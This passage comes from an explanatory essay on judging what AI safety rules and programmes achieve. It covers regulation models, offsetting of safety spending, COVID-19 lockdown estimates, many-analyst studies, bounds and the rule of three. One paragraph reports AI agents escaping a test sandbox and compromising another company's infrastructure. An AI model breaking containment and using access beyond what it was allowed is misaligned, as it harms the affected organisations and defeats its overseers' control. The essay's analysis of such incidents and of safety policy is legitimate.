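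In this example the rule backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. If the minimum is lower, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. If it is higher, the product becomes safer than it was without regulation, although the deployer pays for all of the safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule on the deployer will backfire whenever costs are quadratic in this way and the companies would invest in both safety and performance if unregulated. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

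The last row shows how a stronger rule on both companies can benefit both. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue, so without regulation both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. The developer knows this and holds back too. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A legal minimum can help both companies by making their promises binding.

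These results are theoretical, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". In the model, safety is a single number and the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves out. This may be unrealistic. In Laufer's own example of software that summarises doctors' notes, the company that builds the software can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. If the deployer can't fix those weaknesses and regulators test for them, a developer that neglects safety will lose customers, so it has less reason to neglect it. If the tests miss them, the product could comply with the rule and be even less safe than the theoretical model predicts.

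Competition could also change the result, because a real deployer facing a strict duty might switch to a developer with a safer model. The mathematical analysis has only one developer and one deployer, so it leaves this out. Researchers could find out which response is stronger by tracking developers' safety testing before and after a rule that binds only deployers in one industry. Developers that sell little to that industry would be the comparison group.

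### Would the safety work have happened anyway?

Some people in AI safety argue that researchers and funders should also consider how everyone else adjusts to their work. One version of this argument from 2026 has four premises:

1. Companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, because accidents damage their brands and lead to lawsuits and regulation. They invest until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than a dollar spent on making their models more capable.
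2. If someone else does safety work that companies would have paid for, the companies spend less on it themselves.
3. Warning signs, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, and they put more effort into safety.
4. More effort leads to fewer warning signs, awareness fades, and effort falls again, much as a thermostat turns the heating down once a room is warm.

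According to this argument, a lot of safety work has almost no net effect, even if it works as designed. Money would achieve more if spent on work that companies wouldn't fund and that doesn't hide warning signs, such as policy advocacy or methods for verifying an international treaty.

The argument has substantial qualifications. People who care about safety may do the work better than those a company would otherwise have hired, and some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interests require. Governments and companies may respond late, or too much or too little, so safety effort may be far from equilibrium at any given time. This feedback also stops working once AI systems are capable enough that the first serious failure could be irreversible. Companies may also respond to policy advocacy by spending more on lobbying.

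The second premise is true only to the extent that outside work replaces what companies would have done. Suppose a charity spends $10 million on safety research, including $6 million on work an AI company was about to pay for. If the company then cuts its safety budget by $6 million, total safety spending rises by $4 million. The increase is zero only if the company would have paid for all of the work. Outside work can also lead companies to do more. If a free testing tool halves the cost of finding a fault, a company may look for faults it would have ignored.

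The history of seat belts shows that companies don't always have a strong commercial reason to provide safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign, which failed to give it an edge over its competitors. Outside work on a feature that customers won't pay for is unlikely to replace a company's own spending. The argument that outside work replaces company spending applies only to commercially useful safety work, and nobody has measured how much of today's safety work is commercially useful. Companies' budgets before and after a free tool or a large grant appeared would provide some evidence of replacement, especially if researchers could compare them with budgets for similar problems that received no outside help.

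### Does safety effort follow warning signs?

Events in the summer of 2026 fit the third premise. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) reports that within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. OpenAI then announced that it was slowing development and working more urgently on monitoring and containment.

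But other things besides the break-in may have prompted OpenAI's announcement. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also cited the "critical" cybersecurity capabilities of a new model, and the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't slow down. Sanders's threat may have been a response to the warning signs, in which case it is part of their effect. The new model's capabilities would have been a reason for caution even if no agent had escaped.

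The fourth premise, that effort falls when warning signs become rare, has less evidence behind it. A company that has built a monitoring system may keep running it through a quiet year, and legislatures seldom repeal safety laws because nothing has gone wrong. Researchers could test the premise by tracking safety staff and computing budgets at several companies for years after an incident. They could also compare near misses that became public by luck, such as when a journalist heard of one, with similar near misses that stayed secret. If companies put more effort into safety after the public ones, publicity was probably the reason.

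Even if effort does fall, the offset may be partial. Suppose a project would directly prevent 10 warning incidents a year. For each incident that people don't see, companies and governments relax enough to let m new ones happen. The net number prevented, R, is then

R = 10 − mR, so R = 10 / (1 + m)

The project prevents 8 incidents if m is 0.25, 5 if m is 1, and only 1 if m is 9. The offset is complete only if people keep relaxing until warning signs return to their old level, as a thermostat would. Nobody knows which value of m is closest to the truth. People also take time to adjust, and any harm the project prevents in the meantime counts as a benefit.

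A weak AI law might make legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem, or it might create a regulator and make a stronger law easier to pass. The weak law's estimated benefit depends heavily on which response an evaluator assumes, and the evidence doesn't settle which is more common.

### Asking participants whether a programme helped

A programme that turns some applicants away can more easily find out what would have happened anyway, because it can compare those applicants with its participants. Programmes that train people for careers in AI safety turn applicants away, yet a 2026 audit of 17 of them found that none had published a comparison group. Those that discussed the counterfactual relied on participants' own opinions. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had specified its outcome measures before a group of participants started.

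Someone who finds an AI safety job after a fellowship can't know whether another fellowship or a direct application would have led to the same job. MATS, a research fellowship and one of the more open programmes, reported that 30 percent of its alumni would have taken part unpaid. People willing to do that might well have entered the field without the fellowship.

A programme could instead compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works because small differences in application scores near the cut-off are a poor guide to who is the better candidate. Suppose that 80 percent of those just above the cut-off are working in AI safety 18 months later, against 65 percent of those just below it. The programme's effect on these people is then 15 percentage points, although it could truthfully report a figure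 of 80 percent.

The effect on the field may be smaller still. If employers would have filled two-thirds of those extra jobs with equally good people, only 5 of the 15 points are a net gain. Participants can't report this, but employers could say whom they would have hired instead. Their answers would still only help estimate how many more people work in the field, and showing that this work reduced harm would take further evidence.

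With 30 people on each side of the cut-off, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants may also have joined a similar programme, which would make both programmes look less useful than they are. And if a few outstanding participants produce most of the benefit, comparing borderline applicants is a poor way to measure it. Programme staff also object that their main aim is to get people into the field faster. Evaluators can measure this with the same comparison by recording how long each applicant took to find a first job in AI safety.

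### The Lucas critique

A correct estimate of one intervention's net effect may still be wrong for a different intervention, or even for a longer version of the same one. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976. In past data, for example, high inflation often went with low unemployment. But that relationship held partly because people weren't expecting the government to raise inflation deliberately. A government that did so to create jobs might create fewer than it hoped, because workers would come to expect higher prices and demand higher wages.

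The Lucas critique applies to AI whenever users or companies plan ahead. Suppose an image generator's filter fails without warning for a weekend, and users make 50 more abusive images a day than usual. Removing the filter permanently could add far more than 50 a day, since people would hear about it and come to the site to make such images. Similarly, a new filter might stop 80 of every 100 abusive requests in a one-week trial but eventually stop only 50 if it is permanent, because users would have more reason to find and share wordings that get past it.

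McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how economists can sometimes deal with this problem. A series of surprise changes in interest rates generally has different effects from an announced new rule that produces the same rates, because people who know the rule can act on it in advance. McKay and Wolf therefore combine evidence from several kinds of surprise, including news about future policy, to match what people would expect under the new rule. With only two measures of monetary surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual, they closely approximated several alternative rules for the Federal Reserve, but not a fixed interest rate.

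McKay and Wolf's method assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect, and that people care only about the policy they expect, not the reasons for it. AI rules could easily violate the second assumption. If a government restricts a model, companies may conclude that officials know of a danger, and they may become more careful with other models too. McKay and Wolf also say the method is less suited to policies that permanently change the economy's normal state, which further limits its use for AI laws.

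A company that introduces a limit, such as a cap on how many images each user can make, could test how much users' responses depend on how long they expect the limit to last. It could impose the limit for one week on some randomly chosen users and permanently on others, tell each group which applies, and compare the groups' behavior during the first week.

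## When the conclusion depends on the model

Economists need a model both to predict how people would respond to a new rule and to estimate what an old rule did. A model here means the set of assumptions used to turn data into an estimate, such as whether to compare amounts or percentages. Model dependence means that the conclusion changes when a researcher replaces one defensible modelling choice with another. The two regressions on AI content in election campaigns had this problem, since their estimates had opposite signs. The tests of deepfake risk had it too, since the size of a fall could depend on how the analyst treated months without incidents.

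Suppose several states pass an AI law, and incidents rise everywhere.

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with the law | 20 | 30 | +10 | 1.5 |
| Other states | 60 | 75 | +15 | 1.25 |

Incidents rose from 20 to 30 in the regulated states and from 60 to 75 in the unregulated states. An analyst who compares counts assumes that, without the law, the regulated states would also have had 15 more incidents, for a total of 35, and concludes that the law prevented 5. An analyst who compares ratios assumes that their incidents would also have grown by 25 percent, to 25, and concludes that the law raised incidents by 20 percent.

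Both analysts assume parallel trends, one in amounts and the other in percentages. At most one can be right, because the two groups started at different levels and incidents in the other states changed.

Unlike sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from chance, this disagreement does not shrink as data accumulate. If incidents arrive at random, the chance error on the estimate of −5 is typically about √(20 + 30 + 60 + 75), or 14, so neither analyst should be confident. If every number in the table were 100 times larger, the first analyst would find that the law prevented 500 incidents, with a 95 percent interval from about 230 to 770. The second would find that it raised incidents by 20 percent, with an interval from 12 to 28 percent. Both results would be highly significant, but they would still contradict each other.

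To choose between the ratio model and the count model, we need to know why incidents rose in the other states. The ratio model is better if the number of users grew by 25 percent in every state, and the count model is better if a new group of scammers caused 15 incidents in each set of states. Earlier years can also help. If incidents had risen from 16 to 20 in the regulated states the year before, and from 48 to 60 in the others, the ratio model would have predicted the regulated states' total exactly, while the count model would have predicted 28, which is 8 too many. But most AI incident records are too short or too patchy for this check.

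### The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted

Epidemiologists had a long dispute of this kind over COVID-19 restrictions, with far better data than anyone has on harm from AI. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that restrictions in 11 countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.5 million. The estimate depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, proceeded as follows:

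1. They worked backwards from recorded deaths to the infections that had caused them some weeks earlier, using fixed estimates of how many infected people die and how long this takes.
2. They assumed that R changed only when a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools, and that it changed immediately.
3. They assumed that each type of measure cut R by the same percentage in every country. They made an exception for the last measure in each country, usually a lockdown, whose effect could vary.
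4. For the counterfactual, they kept R at its starting level, about 3.8 on average, and counted the deaths that would have followed.

By 4 May, the average R had fallen to 0.66. In the model, most of the drop came from lockdowns, which cut R by an estimated 81 percent.

The interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million covers uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that the second or fourth step is wrong. If people stayed at home because the news frightened them, the second step wrongly attributes the result to government action. The fourth step assumes that people would have carried on as usual while hospitals filled up. Flaxman and colleagues call the counterfactual "illustrative only" and expect that R would have fallen somewhat without any government action, which makes their estimate too high. They also note that overwhelmed hospitals would have saved fewer patients, which makes it too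 low.

The estimate spread more widely than its caveats. According to *The coronavirus response*, people had accessed the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state reportedly used it in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The counterfactual also depends on how much people differ. In a standard model where everyone is equally likely to catch the virus, an R of 3.8 means that about 97 percent of the population eventually does. In reality some people have many more contacts than others. They tend to be infected early, and the epidemic then slows sooner. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, give a formula for the share of people infected, x, that allows for this:

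x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)R₀x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

R₀ is the starting value of R, and λ (lambda) is larger when people differ more. With λ at 2.9, the value cited for England and Scotland, and R₀ at 3.8, x is about 58 percent. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the 3.1 million would fall below 2 million. This is only a rough calculation, but it puts the answer far outside the published interval.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary also called *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that R falls automatically as the virus runs out of people to infect, and they say the model contradicts this. This effect can explain very little of the fall in R by May. Flaxman and colleagues estimate that at most 4 percent of the population had been infected by then, and a large Spanish survey closely matched their estimate for Spain. Immunity in 4 percent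 of people would lower R from 3.8 to about 3.6, or to about 3.4 if people differ as much as Wood and colleagues suggest. R fell to 0.66 mainly because people changed their behaviour, but it is hard to determine how much of that change governments caused.

### A second model from the same team

The Imperial College team had also built a model in which R depends on how much people move around, measured with Google's location data, and had applied this model to the United States. *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) applied both models to the same European countries, along with a third that combined them.

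| Model | What can change R | Finding on lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| First | Government measures | The most effective measure |
| Second | People's movements | Little or no benefit, because R was already low |
| Third | Both | No consistent effect, while banning public events helped |

In the first model, lockdowns cut R by about 80 percent. In the second, R had already fallen below 1 by the time lockdown began in four of the ten countries that locked down, and was between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. Judged by eye, both models fit the daily deaths about equally well, but the second did better on formal measures of fit.

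The second model fits the actual deaths better, which suggests that people had already cut their contacts by the time they had to. But we can't tell from this whether they would have kept it up for six weeks without an order, so the better fit doesn't make the model a better guide to how many people would have died without lockdowns. The third model adjusts for movement. Since lockdowns work by keeping people at home, its estimate of a lockdown's effect leaves out the infections prevented in this way.

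Chin and colleagues also say little about the 3.1 million figure, which compares having all the measures with having none. That total could be right even if lockdowns added almost nothing to the earlier measures. Their published conclusion, that the impacts of lockdown are "uncertain and highly model dependent", fits this evidence better than a claim that lockdowns did nothing.

Sweden provides another reason to doubt the 81 percent. It never had a lockdown, so its last measure in the model was a ban on public events. The published code attributes a 71 percent fall in R to that ban in Sweden, but a fall of less than 2 percent to the same kind of ban in the other ten countries. It is hard to see why the ban would have worked so much better in Sweden. More likely, R was falling for several reasons over several weeks, and the model assigned most of the fall to whichever measure came last. The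 order of the measures also depends partly on how they are coded. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and the choice of date changes which measure counts as the last.

Flaxman and colleagues accept that the measures came too close together to separate most of their effects. They make an exception for lockdown, whose estimated effect stayed large in every country that imposed it, even when the model let the effect differ freely between countries. But this check keeps the assumption that R can change only on the date of a measure, so it can't detect a gradual fall that began earlier.

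### Did infections fall before the lockdowns?

In one country after another, cases rose until a lockdown began and then fell. Wood and colleagues point out that this would have happened even if lockdowns had no effect, because governments used lockdowns as a last resort, while cases were still rising, and every wave has to end eventually. Seeing the pattern in many countries is therefore not evidence that lockdowns worked, though many people took it that way.

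Wood and colleagues estimated when infections had peaked by working backwards from daily deaths in ten countries, without assuming that R changed only on particular dates. Infections peaked at the time of the lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first and Italy's second. In the others, they peaked before the lockdown or fell without one. Wood and colleagues conclude that full lockdowns were largely unnecessary for reversing the waves. They add that lockdowns may have made infections fall faster, since Sweden and Switzerland had longer waves when they stayed open.

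Their method has its own assumption, that infections change smoothly over time. If infections actually rose until the day of the lockdown and then collapsed, a smooth curve fitted to them might bend too early. Jason Wyse and colleagues raised a version of this concern in the journal's published discussion. Another contribution argued that daily deaths alone can't determine the timing, and that the early peak was partly a product of the model.

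Wood and colleagues had tested their method on simulated epidemics with a sudden collapse, and it still got the timing right. For England's first wave, they also had a survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and the answers put the peak slightly earlier still. The survey relies on people's memories, but it doesn't use deaths, so it is an independent check on the English result. The other countries had no such survey.

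More generally, Whitehouse, Rimella and Whiteley (2025) point out in their *contribution to the Discussion of 'Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* that making a model more realistic adds quantities that researchers have to estimate. If two versions of the model imply the same totals for a large population, researchers can't distinguish them using data on totals and need data on individuals.

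Studies with comparison groups tended to find smaller effects. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on US data and found that those without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effects, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily. A study quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) compared Sweden and South Korea, which had used milder measures, with eight countries that had closed businesses and ordered people to stay at home. It found no clear additional benefit from the stricter measures in any of the eight. But two countries are a small comparison group, and growth in recorded cases depends partly on how many people get tested.

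Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects*, reanalysed the data behind Germany's official evaluation with nine methods. German states had often introduced several measures together. Statisticians describe this problem with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

where r² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other measures predict. Some of the factors exceeded 100, which means that the other measures predicted more than 99 percent of that variation. The standard error is then over ten times as large as it would be if the measures had varied independently. Müller and colleagues found that few restrictions had a clear effect. Limits on public spaces did in several models, but one model put even their effect close to zero.

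The estimated benefit of vaccination was much more robust. A corrected version of one model implied that vaccines were about 75 percent effective against infection, which is roughly consistent with clinical trials. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study by Chin and colleagues, so the critiques are not fully independent.

### Seventy-three teams, one dataset

In the COVID-19 dispute, most groups chose their own data and methods. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) held the data fixed in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* to see how much the analysts' choices mattered. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits.

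The teams produced 1,253 models with numerical results. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9 percent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said the data couldn't test it in 12.

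Neither the researchers' expertise nor their attitudes to immigration explained the differences. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include. Together, these decisions and the researchers' characteristics left 95.2 percent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

Engzell (2023) argues in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that it would be excessive to distrust social science because of this result. One reason is that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The surveys asked about six areas of policy, and the teams could measure immigration in at least two ways. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, in which case two teams could disagree and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted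 to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than to find the best test.

Engzell's point is fair, but it probably explains only part of the spread. The choice of survey question was one of the recorded decisions, and all the research design decisions together explained 2.6 percent of the variation.

The hypothesis that a chatbot safeguard reduced harm is vague. One team might count reports to the company, another hospital visits, and a third might compare users of different chatbots. Even with a precise hypothesis, the teams would prepare the data differently. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams processed the images the same way.

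### Plans, multiple specifications and placebo outcomes

Researchers can reduce this danger by writing down their analysis plan before they see the results. For the pharmacist's helpline, the plan would name the outcome, the comparison group, the period, and whether the analyst will compare amounts or percentages. An analyst who has committed to percentages can't then switch to amounts just because they look more flattering. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, so evaluators still have time to publish such plans before any results exist.

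A plan prevents people from choosing a model because of its result, but the model they choose in advance may still be wrong. Breznau and colleagues required every team to submit a plan before running its models, but the results still diverged. Events can also make a plan obsolete. Someone who wrote a plan in December 2025 to evaluate a new filter on Grok would not have anticipated a paywall, several government investigations and a worldwide craze in the next three weeks.

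Another remedy is to report every defensible version of the analysis. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* estimates that night-time curfews reduced transmission by 13 percent, and checks its results with 17 sensitivity analyses covering 86 sets of conditions. It argues that estimates that are highly sensitive to modelling assumptions shouldn't guide policy.

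These checks can't expose an error that all the versions share. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) made this objection to a different COVID-19 study, which called its conclusions highly robust. The study varied many assumptions but kept the most important one, that no unmeasured difference between regions affected both their policies and the spread of the virus.

Counting how many versions agree can also mislead. In the example at the start of this section, an analyst could run 48 versions that compare counts, each with different control variables, and two that compare ratios. If the control variables made little difference, 96 percent of the versions would show that the law prevented incidents, but only because the analyst tried more versions of one model. Reporting the two groups separately and explaining what each assumes would be more informative.

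Openness about conflicting results also carries a political risk. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that people can use contradictory findings to suggest that science is unreliable, and cites the use of this tactic to delay action on climate change. An AI company that opposes a law could similarly commission several analyses and present their disagreement as proof that nobody knows whether the law works.

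A placebo outcome is one that the suspected confounder should affect but the intervention shouldn't. The chatbot company could use the number of billing complaints. Suppose reported poisonings fell by a third after the company introduced the safeguard. If billing complaints also fell by a third, the likely explanation is that fewer people were using the chatbot or that fewer were reporting problems. If billing complaints stayed level, those explanations are less plausible.

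The test's reliability depends on the choice of outcome. A mild flu season would reduce questions about medicine without affecting billing, so the analyst couldn't detect it from billing complaints. The analyst might also wrongly dismiss a real effect if the safeguard annoyed some users so much that they left, since their departure would reduce billing complaints. And if there are only ten complaints a month, a drop of a third could easily be chance.

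### Bounds

A researcher can state how much the trends might have differed, rather than assume they were exactly parallel, and calculate the range of possible effects. If the difference-in-differences estimate is −5 incidents and the trends could have differed by up to d incidents in either direction, the effect lies between −5 − d and −5 + d.

| Largest difference in trends | Range for the effect | What the range implies |
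|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | The law prevented 5 incidents |
| 3 | −8 to −2 | The law prevented between 2 and 8 |
| 6 | −11 to 1 | The law may have prevented up to 11 or caused 1 |

The conclusion that the law prevented harm holds if the trends differed by less than 5, so a reader who doubts the assumption can dispute whether the difference was that small. In the example with the opposite signs, incidents under the ratio model would have risen by 5 in the regulated states and by 15 elsewhere, a difference of 10. If d is 10, the range is −15 to 5, which includes both analysts' answers.

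The economists Charles Manski and John Pepper used bounds in a 2018 study of right-to-carry laws, which make it easier for people to carry concealed guns. Earlier research had produced conflicting results, and Manski and Pepper's data show how this can happen. Virginia adopted such a law in 1989, and its murder rate rose from 7.75 per 100,000 people in 1988 to 8.81 in 1990. Maryland had no such law, and its rate rose more, from 9.63 to 11.55.

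A before-and-after comparison in Virginia suggests that its right-to-carry law added 1.06 murders per 100,000 people. Comparing Virginia with Maryland in 1990 suggests that the law prevented 2.74, and difference-in-differences suggests that it prevented 0.86. If the trends in the two states could have differed by more than 0.86 without the law, we can't tell from the last comparison whether the law raised or lowered the murder rate. Manski and Pepper found that under some assumptions the data are consistent with either an increase or a decrease in crime. Under other assumptions, the laws increased some crimes and reduced others.

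The bounds are useful only if there is a reason for the choice of d. In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth show how to base d on the years before the policy. Suppose the gap between the regulated states and the others never changed by more than 2 incidents from one year to the next before the law. If the trends differed by no more than that afterwards, the effect in the first year is between −7 and −3. If they could have differed by twice as much, it is between −9 and −1. The conclusion that the law reduced incidents fails only if the difference was at least two and a half times as large as any seen before the law. Their method also allows for sampling error, which widens the ranges.

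The ranges also widen over time, because yearly differences can add up. If the trends can drift apart by 2 incidents a year, they can be 6 apart by the third year. An estimate of −5 in that year would then be compatible with no effect.

For AI, the past may be a poor guide to how far trends can diverge. A new image generator could cause a larger difference between states in one month than any seen in the previous three years. Policies that respond to a crisis are especially hard to assess this way, because the crisis is a break with the past. An evaluator can still report how large the difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and let readers judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

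### Is there a correct counterfactual?

Some philosophers think more data alone wouldn't solve the problem. Henschen argues in *The in-principle inconclusiveness of causal evidence in macroeconomics* that economists can't know that one macroeconomic quantity causes another. Their methods all assume, openly or tacitly, that there are no confounders, but Henschen thinks there are likely to be some that nobody can measure or control.

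Expectations are the main example. To test how interest rates affect spending, a researcher would have to hold people's expectations constant, but people may notice the attempt and change their expectations. Surveys don't solve this, in Henschen's view, because nobody can verify what people say they expect. A randomised trial wouldn't be enough either, even if central banks agreed to take part, because there are too few countries for chance to balance out their differences.

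AI policy has similar confounders. A company that expects strict regulation may both support a mild law and improve its safeguards, and outsiders can't observe what it expects.

A more radical doubt is whether the counterfactual exists at all. In *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) recall the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a match that would have lit if someone had scratched it. That claim is true only if the match was dry, there was enough oxygen, and so on, so its truth depends on which background conditions we hold fixed. They doubt that there is a precise answer to what a soldier would have earned without joining the army. The statistician Philip Dawid has made a similar criticism for decades and calls the counterfactual approach essentially metaphysical. According to Höltgen and Williamson, two prominent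 replies to Dawid defended the approach as useful without disputing the conceptual problems, and one suggested that nobody can avoid relying on counterfactuals or something equivalent.

The estimate of 3.1 million deaths has this ambiguity. "Without interventions" could mean a Europe where people ignored the pandemic, or one where governments did nothing but frightened people stayed at home. Similarly, a world without the EU's ban on nudification apps could be one where lawmakers rejected the ban after a public fight, or one where nobody proposed it, and app makers might behave differently in each.

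Evaluators can remove some of this ambiguity by saying exactly which alternative they mean. Höltgen and Williamson go further and replace claims about counterfactuals with predictions that researchers can check. The chatbot company might predict 200 poisonings a quarter if everyone has the safeguard and 300 if nobody does. It could then test the first prediction on people who have the safeguard and the second on people who don't. When a law covers everyone, however, researchers can test only one of the two predictions, so the other still depends on a model.

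No method can prove which counterfactual is correct, as the sceptics say, but researchers can often reject a claim without knowing the exact answer. In the earlier example, if the trends differed by at most 3, the law neither increased incidents nor prevented 20 of them. *Reply to Discussion by authors of Mishra et al*, which is about a different model of local outbreaks, suggests that conflicting estimates may even be an advantage if people understand how the models differ.

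The COVID-19 models differ in many of their conclusions, but together they rule out some popular claims. Far too few people had been infected by spring 2020 for population immunity to explain why the epidemic receded. A full lockdown was not necessary everywhere, since even in the model that attributed most of the reduction in transmission to lockdowns, Sweden's R was below 1 without one. It is still unclear whether lockdowns made infections fall faster and, if so, by how much.

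The same reasoning applies to some AI products. The two analyses of Waymo's safety imply very different numbers of injury crashes prevented, but for Waymo's cars to be no safer per mile than the average human driver, the human benchmark in both analyses would have to be several times too high.

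## Disasters that have not happened

Researchers can judge Waymo's safety because its cars have been in enough crashes to estimate a crash rate. But some AI safety measures aim to prevent disasters that have never happened, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help. If a government adopts such a measure and ten years pass without a disaster, that is only weak evidence that the measure worked, as supporters may claim, or that it was unnecessary, as critics may claim.

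### The rule of three

Suppose disasters happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of n years without one is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a quiet record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If no disaster happens in n years, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After ten years without a disaster, the limit is 0.3 a year, or three disasters a decade. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent a year takes about 300 years without one. ChatGPT has been public for four years, so having no disasters in that time could rule out only rates above 0.75 a year.

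The same rule works for patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, which makes organs easier to see on a scan. It has caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients, while the old agent causes them in 15 of every 10,000. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Even if the two were equally dangerous, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of 167 patients would have a reaction.

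Treating the upper limit as a best guess can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues got 5.3 percent when they used what medical experts knew about the test. The upper limit seemed cautious but made the danger look smaller. Similarly, after ten years without a disaster, an evaluator who took the upper limit of 0.3 a year as the rate without a safeguard would credit a perfect safeguard with preventing three disasters a decade, even if the true rate was close to zero.

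The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant and that somebody would have noticed a disaster. For drug trials with no recorded side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and for how long. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four. The tenth launch also took place in unusually cold weather, so the earlier flights were a poor guide to it. Years without a disaster from weak AI models are likewise a poor guide to stronger models, because the conditions are different.

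To judge a safeguard, we also need to know how likely a disaster-free decade would have been without it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a safeguard is equally likely to prevent every disaster or none. The table shows how confident the evaluator should be, after ten disaster-free years, that the safeguard works.

| Disasters a year without the safeguard | Chance of ten quiet years anyway | Confidence that the safeguard works |
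|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99% |

A decade without a disaster is strong evidence for a safeguard only if disasters would have been frequent without it. A claim that a safeguard prevented a rare disaster therefore depends almost entirely on other evidence about what would have happened without it.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000 problem

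In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, limited production of CFCs and similar chemicals. Atmospheric scientists estimate its benefits by simulating the "world avoided", meaning the world as it would have been without the treaty. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2008) assumes that production grew by 3 percent a year from 1974. In its simulation, the world loses 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065.

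In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues estimated what the treaty had prevented by running one model twice with the same weather records. The first run used measured concentrations of ozone-destroying gases and closely reproduced the real ozone layer, including an unusually severe loss over the Arctic in 2011. In the second run, production of these gases grew by 3 percent a year after 1987. By 2013 the Antarctic ozone hole was 40 percent larger in that run, and a deep hole had also opened over the Arctic in 2011. Ultraviolet levels in the United Kingdom were more than 14 percent higher.

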